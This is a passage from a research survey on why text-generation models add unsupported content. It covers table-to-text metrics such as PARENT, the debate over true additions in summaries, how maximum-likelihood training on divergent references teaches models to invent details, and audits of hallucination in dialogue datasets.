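| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| Fact extraction (precision and recall) | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT-C | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT-W | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

ROUGE's average is near zero because it combines a moderate positive result on the four models with a clearly negative one on the 13 settings. The negative result matters in practice because developers often use such scores to choose between settings of the same model, and here ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse ones. PARENT-W did best overall, but fact extraction matched it on the 13 settings, so its lead comes from the other test, which had only four models.

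Both uses of the table contribute to PARENT-W's average correlation, which dropped from 0.838 to 0.168 without the entailment probabilities and to 0.328 without recall against the table.

On the 13 settings, BLEU agreed least with human judgments when divergent references were removed from the test set, leaving only fully supported ones. These references tended to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalized models that included more of it, but human raters did not.

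PARENT also performed well on WebNLG, where the references are much cleaner. PARENT-C had a correlation of 0.877 with ratings of whether a text conveyed the meaning of its data, compared with 0.775 for BLEU. BLEU correlated slightly better with ratings of grammar and fluency.

Neither version of PARENT recognizes paraphrase well, because both work with individual words. PARENT-W also ignores which entry a word comes from. The table lists Skokie, Illinois, as Dahlquist's place of death, but a sentence saying he was born there would earn credit for "born", "Skokie" and "Illinois", which all occur in the table. PARENT is therefore better suited to catching information from outside the table than to catching intrinsic hallucinations, which rearrange the source's own material.

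PARENT is also weak at judging single sentences. Given two descriptions of the same table, it matched the human choice about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human judgements, since only one worker judged each pair. Even so, PARENT is much more useful for ranking models over a large test set than for checking whether a particular output is faithful.

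Later tests were less favourable to PARENT. *Data-QuestEval* (2021) introduced a metric that scores outputs through question answering, without a reference. On WebNLG, its correlation with human ratings of meaning was 73.5 on a scale of 100, against 64 for PARENT. On outputs from newer and more fluent WikiBio systems, it was the only metric tested that correlated significantly with such ratings.

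PARENT has remained in use nonetheless. Mahapatra and Garain included it among their six metrics in 2024, and *SCOPE* (2025) used its recall component to measure faithfulness, along with an entailment classifier and preference judgements by GPT-4. Recall is an odd choice for this purpose, because it measures how much of the table an output covers and does not penalize additions. Invented content lowers the precision component instead.

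Newer methods often don't use a reference. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares how well people and language models mark the exact words in an output that are wrong given the data. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) turns each generated statement into a short Python program and runs it on the table, which suits claims about quantities. But *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), which tested models on ToTTo, concludes that reference-based metrics are insufficient on their own and that measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

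## Is unsupported content always a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may contain information that its source lacks. Some accept an addition if it is true and helps the reader. Others want every statement, even a true one, to be traceable to the source. Their position also determines which references they consider defective training data. But the truth of an addition matters less in training data than in a finished summary, because a model can learn to add information without learning the facts needed to make it accurate.

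### The case for accepting true additions

Maynez and colleagues, who found unsupported content in XSum summaries, would accept hallucinations that are true and "lead to better summaries". They argue that people naturally draw on what they know when they summarize. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience reflects an understanding of that audience. They also acknowledge that the field had reached no consensus on whether such content is acceptable.

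*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example. A BBC article about the migrant crisis refers to "Mr Juncker", and a summary by the model BART calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the title nor the first name. Both are correct, and a reader who doesn't follow European politics needs the title to understand the story.

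Summaries of research for the general public depend even more on added background. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used automatic tools to split such summaries into single claims and look for evidence for each one. When only the research paper counted as evidence, the human references scored 0.689, where 1 means that every claim has support. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.724 and 0.752. When the tools could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level of human summaries in the study's four other datasets, which suggests that much of what the writers had added was sound background. On those four datasets, which included news and legal texts, the human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries even when only the source counted, so a strict standard does not always penalize human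 writers.

### The case for traceability

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formalize the strict position in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* as a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A system must supply evidence P along with its sentence s, and the sentence passes if a typical listener would agree that "According to P, s".

To apply the standard, annotators first read the output without the source and decide whether they can understand it. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the output. They interpret each sentence in its context, so in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, because a reader can work out his age. The standard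 allows such inferences, but a single unsupported detail makes the whole output fail.

The test measures whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues call verification against a source necessary but not sufficient, and leave the choice of trustworthy sources to whoever builds the system. They also accept that strict attribution can conflict with other aims, such as making small talk.

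In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) argue that faithfulness matters more than factuality in climate question answering, where a system retrieves passages from documents and a language model answers from them. Models may inevitably make things up about rarely discussed topics, but if every fact has to come from the passages, a user can check the answer. Factuality is also harder to measure than faithfulness. To test it, they searched a collection of climate documents for evidence of each claim, but the search failed to find support for some true claims, so they treat their factuality scores as minimums.

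A lot of ordinary journalism fails the strict standard. In a sample of 200 CNN/DM articles, only 54.1% of the references that annotators could understand passed, compared with 87.2% to 99.4% of the summaries by three models. One reference adds that Blackpool are bottom of the Championship, which the article does not mention, probably because the journalist assumed that sports readers knew the table. Tejaswin and colleagues had found defects in only 18% of CNN/DM references, less than half the share that failed here.

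Part of the gap probably comes from very small details. In a question-answering example, three of five annotators rejected an answer about "Ann Veneman" because the document contained only "Veneman" and "she". On that reading, "Jean-Claude Juncker" would fail for the first name alone. The highest score on CNN/DM went to a model that only copies sentences from the article, so a developer who used this standard alone would favour copying.

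### Telling true additions from false ones

Anyone who wants to keep true additions needs a way to recognize them. Cao and colleagues labelled all 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. If the article did not support an entity, they searched the web for it.

| Status of the entity | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| True addition | 15.5% |
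| False addition | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 1.9% |

Slightly more than half of the additions were true, even though annotators counted an addition as false if they found no information about it. The share was far higher than the roughly 6% in the 2020 study of XSum, which tested older models and judged whole summaries.

Their detection method compares two probabilities. One summary in the sample concerns a chameleon found in "a Cardiff park". The article mentions Marl Park and the animal charity RSPCA Cymru, but not Cardiff. The method blanks out "Cardiff" and calculates:

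- prior = P(Cardiff | the rest of the summary)
- posterior = P(Cardiff | the rest of the summary, the article)

The prior comes from a general language model, and the posterior from a model fine-tuned on XSum to fill such blanks when given the article. For an entity of several tokens, the method multiplies the tokens' probabilities. The idea is that an article usually makes a true addition more likely even without naming it, as "Marl Park" and "Cymru" do here, but gives little support to a false one. The average posterior was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. The method classifies a new entity by majority vote among the 20 labelled examples most similar to it in prior, posterior and whether the entity occurs in the article.

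The classifier judged correctly whether an entity was true in 91% of cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the entity occurs in the article. But about 85% of the entities in the labelled data were true, so a program that called every entity true would already score around 85%. When the classifier also had to separate true additions from supported entities, it identified only 56% of the false additions, and only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were correct. That may be good enough to sort a large dataset, but not to confirm that a single summary is accurate.

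Cao and colleagues also asked where BART had learned the true additions. They trained a second blank-filling model on CNN/DM instead of XSum, and it gave many of the true additions a very low probability. The entities whose probabilities differed most between the two models appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, but 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/DM. Some of the knowledge therefore came from XSum's training data, and removing pairs from that data would remove some of that knowledge.

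### Additions that outside knowledge can support

Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, examined where the additions in reference summaries come from. In XSum, 59.9% of the places named in the references do not appear in the article. They looked up each article's entities in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and found that 31.6% of the missing places were one link away from those entities.

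The main example from Dong and colleagues is an article about a fire at Plasgran in Wimblington. The reference summary describes a fire at "a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire", though the article names neither the type of factory nor the county. Wikidata links Plasgran to plastic recycling and Wimblington to Cambridgeshire. Dong and colleagues conclude that such references are not aberrations, because the people who wrote them used ordinary world knowledge to connect the summary to the story.

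The 31.6% probably overstates how much a reader could infer. One step through Wikidata yields an average of 790 facts per article, and the right place can be among them with nothing to show it is relevant. The article and one step together covered 59.8% of the places in references, and extending the chain to three steps raised this only to 60.3%. The remaining places may be missing from Wikidata, or known only to someone who covered the story.

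These findings bring the two positions closer together. Rashkin and colleagues' standard allows evidence from any identified collection, including a database of linked facts. The article alone doesn't support "Cambridgeshire", but the word would meet the standard if the system also supplied the Wikidata entry for Wimblington. A strict reader could then accept the extra information, because they objected to the lack of evidence for it.

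### Why a journalist's additions differ from a model's

A model trained on XSum also summarized the Wimblington article, and it reported a fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire. The journalist named Cambridgeshire because they knew, or had checked, where the fire was. The model had learned from many such references that an opening sentence about a fire often names a county, so it added one.

When a journalist's reference names a county that the article doesn't mention, the training pair doesn't show how the journalist knew it. If clues in the article, earlier training or similar stories point to the right county, a model that imitates the journalist adds something true. If they don't, the model may name a county anyway, whereas a journalist who didn't know the county could have left it out. Much of the dispute over whether unsupported content is a fault depends on this difference.

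Liu and colleagues say that human writers more often add context on purpose, while models more often fabricate it. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not count how many of the models' additions were fabricated. An experiment by Cao and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They divided XSum's training pairs into about 50,000 in which every entity in the reference also appears in the article, and about 150,000 in which at least one does not. They trained BART on different mixtures of the two groups. With the number of pairs held constant, increasing the second group's share reduced the number of true entities in the model's summaries but raised their ROUGE scores.

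If the journalists' additions were true, training on true statements made the model's statements less accurate. The classifier described above, not human annotators, judged the entities in this experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The same trend appeared with a second model, PEGASUS.

### What each position implies for cleaning data

A strict filter removes every pair whose reference goes beyond its source. On XSum, the entity test used in this experiment would discard about three quarters of the training data, including references like the one about Cambridgeshire, which are true and useful. It would also reject some supported references. Wikidata lists 18 ways of writing "United States of America", so a reference could fail for using "US" where the article has "America". The test would still accept an unsupported claim that contains no new name. Dong and colleagues chose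 not to filter this way, and wanted to make summaries more accurate without making them copy more.

Someone can welcome true additions in a finished summary and still not want to train a model on them. The tolerant position seems to call for a filter that removes only false additions, which would remove very little from XSum if the journalists' additions are true. The model would then keep learning to add details for which it has no basis.

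Cao and colleagues ran their classifier on every entity in the training references and penalized the model for producing the ones marked false, instead of discarding whole pairs. The references are presumably true, so many of these entities were probably correct but impossible to predict from the article, and a model should not learn to imitate them. The share of true entities in the model's summaries rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share that were true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because they come from the same classifier that guided the training. A separate automatic measure of support from the article also improved, from 34.6 to 37.3, and ROUGE fell only slightly, from 45.1 to 44.6.

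Another approach is to give the model the knowledge that the writer had. Dong and colleagues used a second model with access to Wikidata facts to replace entities in finished summaries, for example changing "Oxfordshire" to "Cambridgeshire". Across XSum, the share of places that matched the reference rose from 66.3% to 70.6%. For people and organizations, however, the revisions did more harm than good. Among organizations that the article did not mention, matches fell from 66.8% to 50.1%. Annotators preferred the revised entity in 26.7% of 288 judgements and the original in 22.3%, and considered both wrong in 31.3%. Wikidata's facts can also be wrong for the article's date. For example, it gives the current US president, who may not have been in office when the article appeared.

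Thulke and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge before training instead. For each unsupported claim in a training answer, a developer would search for a supporting passage and add it to the source. The answer could then stay in the dataset unchanged, and the model would train on it alongside the supporting passage.

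## How does training on such pairs teach a model to invent?

A model trained on divergent pairs scores best when it writes as the human writers did, including adding information as often as they did. From thousands of references, it can learn that a summary of a medical review usually gives a date. When the input has no clue to the date, the model can't learn which one to give, so it produces a plausible one.

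### What the best possible model does

Many different references could accompany the same source. For a source x, let r(y | x) be the probability that the human-written reference is the text y, and let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Maximum-likelihood training minimizes the average of −log p over all training pairs, known as the *log loss*. For one source, the expected loss splits into two parts:

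−Σ r(y | x) log p(y | x) = −Σ r(y | x) log r(y | x) + Σ r(y | x) log [r(y | x) ÷ p(y | x)]

Each sum runs over all possible texts y. The first term on the right depends only on how varied the human references are, so training can't change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the writers'. It is zero when p and r are the same for every text and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model exactly reproduces the distribution of references.

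Now add up the probabilities of all the texts that contain something x does not support. Because the two distributions are the same, the totals are too:

p(unsupported | x) = r(unsupported | x)

If 60% of the references for a certain kind of source contain information that isn't in the source, then 60% of the texts sampled from a perfectly trained model will too. A model that added such information less often would have a higher loss.

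Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that the penalty for ignoring bad references has no upper limit. A model that gave zero probability to a single reference would have an infinite loss. Their example is a Gigaword headline about a Microsoft software upgrade that ends in "Thursday", a day that the source sentence never mentions. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here, they argue, must also invent dates for other articles. In their sample of 300 headlines, 35% required new facts. The average loss on these was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on the rest, so about a third of the headlines produced nearly half of the total loss. (Their remedy is to ignore the examples with the highest loss.)

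The derivation describes an ideal case. Training data usually has only one reference per source, so a real model has to estimate the distribution from similar sources. Developers also rarely sample directly from the estimated distribution, and the method they use to choose words can change how often the model invents something.

### A worked example: dates in medical summaries

Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes its reviews with a technical abstract and a plain-language summary. Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, paired the two to train models that simplify medical writing. To get passages with matching content, they kept each abstract only from its main results onward, which removed the section on search methods, including when the search was done. They also trimmed the summaries but kept the parts about the evidence,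 which often include how recent it is. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, observed that some of the resulting references contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that is not in the input.

Suppose that 60% of the references contain this sentence, that its date is equally likely to be any of 120 months, and that nothing in the input helps predict whether the sentence appears or which date it gives. The model then has to learn how often the sentence appears and how likely each date is.

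The first is whether to write the sentence. If the model writes it with probability q, its average loss on this choice, in natural logarithms, is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A cautious model that wrote the sentence only 1% of the time would have a loss of 2.77, about four times as high. Training therefore pushes the model to write the sentence about as often as the writers did.

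The model must also choose a month. The best it can do is give each of the 120 possible months an equal probability, for a loss of ln 120, or 4.79. Putting 90% on one month and spreading the rest evenly would raise the average loss to 7.02. More training pairs don't help, because the model can't infer the date of a new review from the dates of others. It can therefore learn to include the sentence without learning which month belongs in it.

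If the input did contain the date, the model could reduce this part of the loss to almost zero by copying it, and the same references would teach the model to copy. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (2023) reproduces a Cochrane sentence reporting a search up to 17 August 2017. Flan-T5, which had not trained on the task's examples, kept that date in its simplified version.

For 1,000 new reviews, the outcome depends on how the model picks its words:

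| Method | Summaries with the sentence | Right month | Wrong month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion to probability | 600 | 5 | 595 |
| Taking the likeliest option at each step | 1,000 | about 8 | about 992 |
| Taking the likeliest complete text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second method always writes the sentence, because the probability of including it is 60% and the probability of leaving it out is 40%. The third never does, if the rest of the summary is equally likely either way. A summary with the sentence and one particular month has a probability of 0.6 ÷ 120, or 0.5%, while a summary without the sentence has a probability of 40%. Finding the most likely complete text is usually impractical, so many systems use *beam search*, which keeps a few of the best partial texts at each step and may include or omit the sentence here.

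Real outputs look much like the first two rows. Flores and Cohan print summaries of one review, about infusing fluid into the womb, from several systems fine-tuned on the Cochrane pairs. One summary gives the date of the evidence as February 2019, another as September 2016, and a third as both May 2017 and March 2017.

A real model's guesses may be more confident than an even spread over 120 months. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models soon learned how common each value was overall. Their score then stayed for a long time at the best level possible without information about individuals, which corresponds to the 4.79 above. They learned who was born where only after repeated exposure to the same people, and as soon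 as they did, they began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. A summarizer that memorizes the dates of its training reviews might likewise be overconfident when dating a new review.

### Do trained models match the rate in their data?

Flores and Cohan's results allow a rough test of the derivation. They fine-tuned BART on five datasets and used a program to look for names, dates, numbers and medical conditions that the source did not contain. They ran the same check on 100 references from each test set:

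| Dataset | References with an unsupported item | BART's outputs with one |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 83% | 76.9% |
| CNN/DM | 74% | 68.1% |
| Cochrane | 68% | 69.3% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 14% | 17.0% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical sentences) | 80% | 35.7% |

In four of the five datasets, the two rates are within seven points of each other, which is less than the sampling error on most of the reference figures. All five models started from the same version of BART, which had already been trained on XSum. The model further trained on ASSET had a rate of 17%, so it had not simply retained the behavior it learned from XSum. But ASSET's task is also easier to do by copying, which may have lowered the rate.

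The program's strictness inflates the figures. On CNN/DM, it flagged about four times as many references as Tejaswin and colleagues did by hand. Comparing references with outputs is still useful because the program applies the same test to both, though false alarms in both could make the match look closer than it is. MedEasi doesn't fit at all, possibly because it has only about 1,400 training pairs and BART went through them just once, which was too little training to learn the pattern.

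Machine translation allows a more precise test because it is easy to count the training pairs that contain a copy of the source sentence instead of a translation. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that their model's probability of starting to copy matched the share of copies in its training data, as the derivation predicts. After copying about three words, the model was almost certain to continue.

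Beam search makes this flaw worse because of that certainty. A copy has only one way to continue, so the complete copy ends up very likely, whereas an invented date splits its probability among many options. Copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in the two datasets that Ott and colleagues examined. On one dataset, beam search produced copies for 2.6% to 3.5% of sentences, with more copies when it kept more candidates. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that planting copies in about 10% of the training data led to copies in about 50% of the output. A model can thus invent more often than its references do, as Dziri and colleagues found in dialogue.

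Models also seem less certain where references go beyond their sources. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) measured the entropy of BART's next-word predictions on the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Entropy is higher when more words are plausible. It averaged 3.115 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.390 at supported words. They suggest that an uncertain model falls back on words that were common in training. This fits the account of slots, but the supported words include easy ones like "the", so part of the gap may exist only because names and numbers are harder to predict.

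### When unsupported content appears during training

The derivation describes the end point of training but not how the model reaches it. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021), Goyal, Xu and colleagues examined BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of fine-tuning on each of three datasets, including XSum. At each stage, the models summarized the same 800 articles, and a classifier estimated the share of sentences with factual errors. Goyal and colleagues expected errors to become rarer as the models learned from the data.

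On XSum, errors became more common during training. Both models copied heavily at first, then began to reword. BART was rewording about as much as the references after 10% of its training, and this changed little afterwards, but its error rate kept rising, so more rewording can't explain the later errors. Goyal and colleagues conclude that with longer training the model learns the quirks and hallucinations of its references. BART's ROUGE score also rose over this period, from 41.9 to 44.7, so a developer who watched only that score would have had reason to continue training.

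They also tracked the probability that a model gave to individual words of the references. The model generally gave unsupported words a lower probability than supported ones throughout training, and learned them later. One XSum reference reports that "Bristol flanker Jack Lam has signed a new two-year contract". The article calls him only "Lam" and does not give his position or the length of the contract. Later in training, the loss was high on "flank", "Jack" and "two". It was low on the "er" that completes "flanker" and on the "year" that follows "two", because these are easy to predict once the uncertain part is given.

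Flores and Cohan found a similar gap on most of their datasets. On Cochrane, after one pass through the data, the average loss was 1.59 on unsupported names, dates and other items and 0.33 on supported ones. On XSum, the loss was lower on unsupported items (0.95) than on supported ones (1.35). Their BART model had been trained on XSum before the experiment, so it may have memorized many of the unsupported details. If so, a low loss on a detail doesn't show that the source supports it.

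### Tracing inventions back to particular references

All this evidence is correlational. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, intervened by planting errors in XSum. Where both an article and its reference mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the reference half of the time. They changed Wales to Scotland, Australia to France, and London to Belfast in the same way. Each swap affected between 0.35% and 1.17% of the training pairs. They chose swaps that a model trained on the original data would not make. After training on the altered data, BART made all four swaps in summaries of new articles.

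This is strong evidence that unsupported content in references causes unsupported content in outputs, even when it is rare in the references. But the planted errors were easier to learn than most natural ones. "China" always replaced "England", so the model could learn which word to insert as well as where. Ladhak and colleagues also don't report how often the model made each swap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the swaps were as frequent in its outputs as in the training data.

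Their main aim was to find the responsible training pairs, starting from a few errors. They first correct each faulty summary by hand. Then they make two copies of the trained model and adjust one slightly towards the corrected summaries and the other towards the faulty ones. Every training pair gets a score:

score = loss under the corrected copy − loss under the faulty copy

A high score means the pair became harder to predict when the model moved away from its error, which suggests that the pair had contributed to the error. Finally, a classifier trained on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring pairs ranks the whole dataset. With five errors per swap, this ranking scored 93 out of 100 for placing the planted pairs at the top. A search for similar wording scored 13, and TracIn, an established method that compares training gradients, scored 3.

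Ladhak and colleagues then studied natural errors. BART trained on a dataset of *New York Times* summaries named a person who did not appear in the article in 18.05% of its summaries. They corrected 20 of these summaries, used the corrections to rank the training pairs, and retrained the model without the top 50,000. The rate fell to 5.24%, and ROUGE fell by two points. Removing 50,000 pairs chosen by TracIn only lowered the rate to 17.86%, so the improvement did not come from having less data. Removing all 23,000 pairs whose references a program had flagged for the same error lowered it to 7.14%.

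Many of the invented people were reviewers. The dataset's references often begin with the name of the article's author, which may not appear in the article text. For a review of the play *Snakebit*, the reference begins "Peter Marks reviews", but the original model generated "Ben Brantley reviews", and the model trained without the flagged references generated "Stephen Holden reviews". After the 50,000 removals, the summary began "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play Snakebit" and named no reviewer. But the model correctly named George Vecsey as the author of a column about the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr., probably because the subject or style offered a clue.

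Vig and colleagues found a similar case when they compared four models' summaries of one CNN/DM article. The two models trained on XSum both wrote "In our series of letters from African-American journalists, filmmaker and columnist", followed by a name. One wrote Farai Sevenzo and the other Don McCullagh, and neither name is in the article. The two models trained on CNN/DM did not use the phrase. Vig and colleagues suspect that both XSum models had memorized it from the training data. If so, the whole sentence was invented, not just the name. This is only one article, and nobody retrained the models without the suspected references, but the shared wording would be hard to explain by chance.

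Newer attribution research gives a reason to prefer experiments that retrain the model. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of large language models have found that estimates of a training example's influence can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting it. Its experiments compare the effects of deleting, emphasizing and rewriting the same examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces open-ended outputs by comparing losses after adjusting a model in opposite directions, an approach similar to Ladhak and colleagues' method. It also checks the results against models retrained from scratch.

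### What the references do not explain

Intrinsic errors don't follow from the derivation. They were much rarer in the XSum references than in the systems' summaries in the 2020 study, so a model that matched its references perfectly would make few. These errors reflect the gap between the systems and such a model, and cleaner references would not necessarily narrow it. Similarly, Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from misleading patterns a model has learned from sound examples, and that it is unclear whether removing training pairs would help with those.

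The derivation also does not explain why pretraining helps. Two of the systems in the 2020 study, TranS2S and BertS2S, were Transformers of the same size trained on the same references, but only BertS2S was pretrained. BertS2S hallucinated less often, and more of its additions were true, so the references alone do not determine the rate of invention. Pretraining can supply some of the fillers that the source lacks, and it probably also helps a model read the source.

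Pretraining can also lead a model to add unsupported content. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces unsupported names in summaries with names from the source. Sometimes the source had no suitable replacement, so the method inserted a wrong name and turned an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one. This happened most with pretrained models, and the paper suggests that associations from pretraining were responsible.

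Such associations can override information in the input. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many of the failed cases, the same model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that were frequent in pretraining, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, which can outweigh a decisive detail in the prompt. Their tests show the pattern of errors but not the process inside the models. Still, the models had the information they needed, so a missing filler can't explain the errors.

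## Do dialogue models invent more than the people they learned from?

Some dialogue models add unsupported content more often than the people whose conversations they trained on, and others less often. The claim that models amplify the problem comes mainly from research on knowledge-grounded dialogue, where replies draw on a snippet of text. In the best-known study, linguists found unsupported content in 62.0% of replies by people and 81.2% of replies by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A model that matched its references perfectly would show no such gap, so divergence in the training data can't fully explain the gap.

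### How crowdworkers wrote the conversations

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets of conversations between pairs of paid crowdworkers. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) contains 22,311 conversations between a "wizard" and an "apprentice". Before each reply, the wizard saw passages from Wikipedia and clicked on the most useful sentence, which became the snippet. Wizards chose no sentence 6.2% of the time. The researchers told them to present the text in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot it.

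Rashkin and colleagues reproduce a typical exchange. An apprentice born in Kentucky asks whether the wizard has been there, and the snippet's only information is that Kentucky is a state in the east south-central region. The wizard answers that their parents are from Kentucky and that they have been to that region a few times. The snippet supports almost none of this, but a reply based only on the snippet would not have answered the question.

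*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes TopicalChat, a dataset of about 11,000 conversations. Workers received news articles, Wikipedia introductions and fun facts from Reddit, and had to keep talking for at least 20 turns. They labelled the source of each message and could choose "Personal Knowledge" as the label. They earned a bonus for conversations of exceptionally high quality.

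The third dataset, CMU-DoG, had stricter rules. For *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) collected 4,112 conversations about 30 films and told workers who held the document not to use their own knowledge. But in about half of the conversations, both workers had the document, and the instructions asked them to imagine that they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it. No document can support a worker's own reaction to a film, so weak incentives to keep to the snippet are only part of the explanation.

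### The 2022 audit

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues had two linguists label 200 training replies from each dataset. Each reply received one of five labels:

- **Entailment:** the snippet supports everything in the reply.
- **Hallucination:** the snippet does not support the reply. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences count here unless they come from the snippet.
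- **Partial hallucination:** the reply mixes supported and unsupported content.
- **Generic:** the reply conveys no factual information, such as "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the snippet supports the reply, but the reply does not fit the conversation. In one example, someone who can't find a job and is considering becoming a counsellor receives a statement about the purpose of marketing.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset. One was GPT-2. Another, DoHA, is based on BART and processes the snippet and the conversation separately. The third, CTRL, is a version of GPT-2 with control tokens, tags in the input that steer it towards objective, supported replies, a method from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021). The same linguists labelled 200 test replies by each model on each dataset. These are the results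 for Wizard of Wikipedia:

| Author of the replies | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total hallucinated | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

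The remaining replies were generic. The paper's text describes GPT-2's rise of 19.2 points as a rise in full hallucination, but it is the rise in full and partial hallucination combined. This total understates how much less GPT-2 used the snippet than the crowdworkers did, because wholly hallucinated replies more than tripled while partly hallucinated ones fell by nearly two thirds. About three quarters of the crowdworkers' replies contained something from the snippet, compared with about 30% of GPT-2's.

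When someone asked for an opinion on cinematography, GPT-2 generated a claim that it was studying the subject and had been a photographer for over 15 years. CTRL's reply repeated the snippet's definition almost word for word. Such copying kept CTRL's hallucination rate low, but 42.0% of its replies did not suit the conversation.

On CMU-DoG, the totals were 66.5% for the crowdworkers, 81.5% for GPT-2, 72.5% for DoHA and 67.0% for CTRL. On TopicalChat, they were 63.9% for the crowdworkers, 79.0% for GPT-2, 78.0% for DoHA and 65.2% for CTRL.

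### How well the claim of amplification holds up

With 200 replies on each side, a gap of less than about nine points could be due to chance. GPT-2 exceeded that margin on all three datasets, and DoHA only on TopicalChat. CTRL had about the same rate as people on two datasets and a far lower one on the third. The audit is good evidence that GPT-2 amplified hallucination, but it does not establish this for dialogue models in general.

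The human rate is also uncertain. Trained crowdworkers labelled another 4,000 training replies from Wizard of Wikipedia for Dziri and colleagues, and classed 74.4% as wholly or partly hallucinated. Compared with that figure, GPT-2's rate is only about seven points higher and DoHA's is lower. The linguists' figures make a fairer comparison, since the same two people judged both the human and the model replies. But the gap between the linguists' 62.0% for human replies and the crowdworkers' 74.4% is too large to be sampling error alone, so the two groups probably applied the labels differently.

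Another weakness is that the human replies came from the training data and the models' replies from the test data. The 2020 study of XSum avoided this problem by comparing references and model summaries of the same articles, and found similar rates of hallucination in both.

Rashkin and colleagues compared people and models on Wizard of Wikipedia's test set and found that the models generally invented less. They used replies that followed a question, 200 by people and 200 by each of four models. Among replies that annotators could understand, the snippet fully supported 15.6% of those by people, 19.8% by the dataset's original model, 39.8% by T5 (a general-purpose model fine-tuned on the dataset), 60.1% by a model trained on many dialogue tasks, and 92.4% by T5 with control tokens. The original model's lead over people is small enough to be chance, but the other three models are clearly ahead.

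This comparison probably favours the models. Apprentices often asked about the wizard's own life, as in the Kentucky example, and a wizard's truthful personal answer failed the test. A model that recited the snippet passed even if it ignored the question, because annotators did not judge relevance. Dinan and colleagues had already found that models stay closer to Wikipedia than people do. In live chats on familiar topics, their generative model's word overlap with the topic's Wikipedia page was 30.0 out of 100, compared with 11.1 for people.

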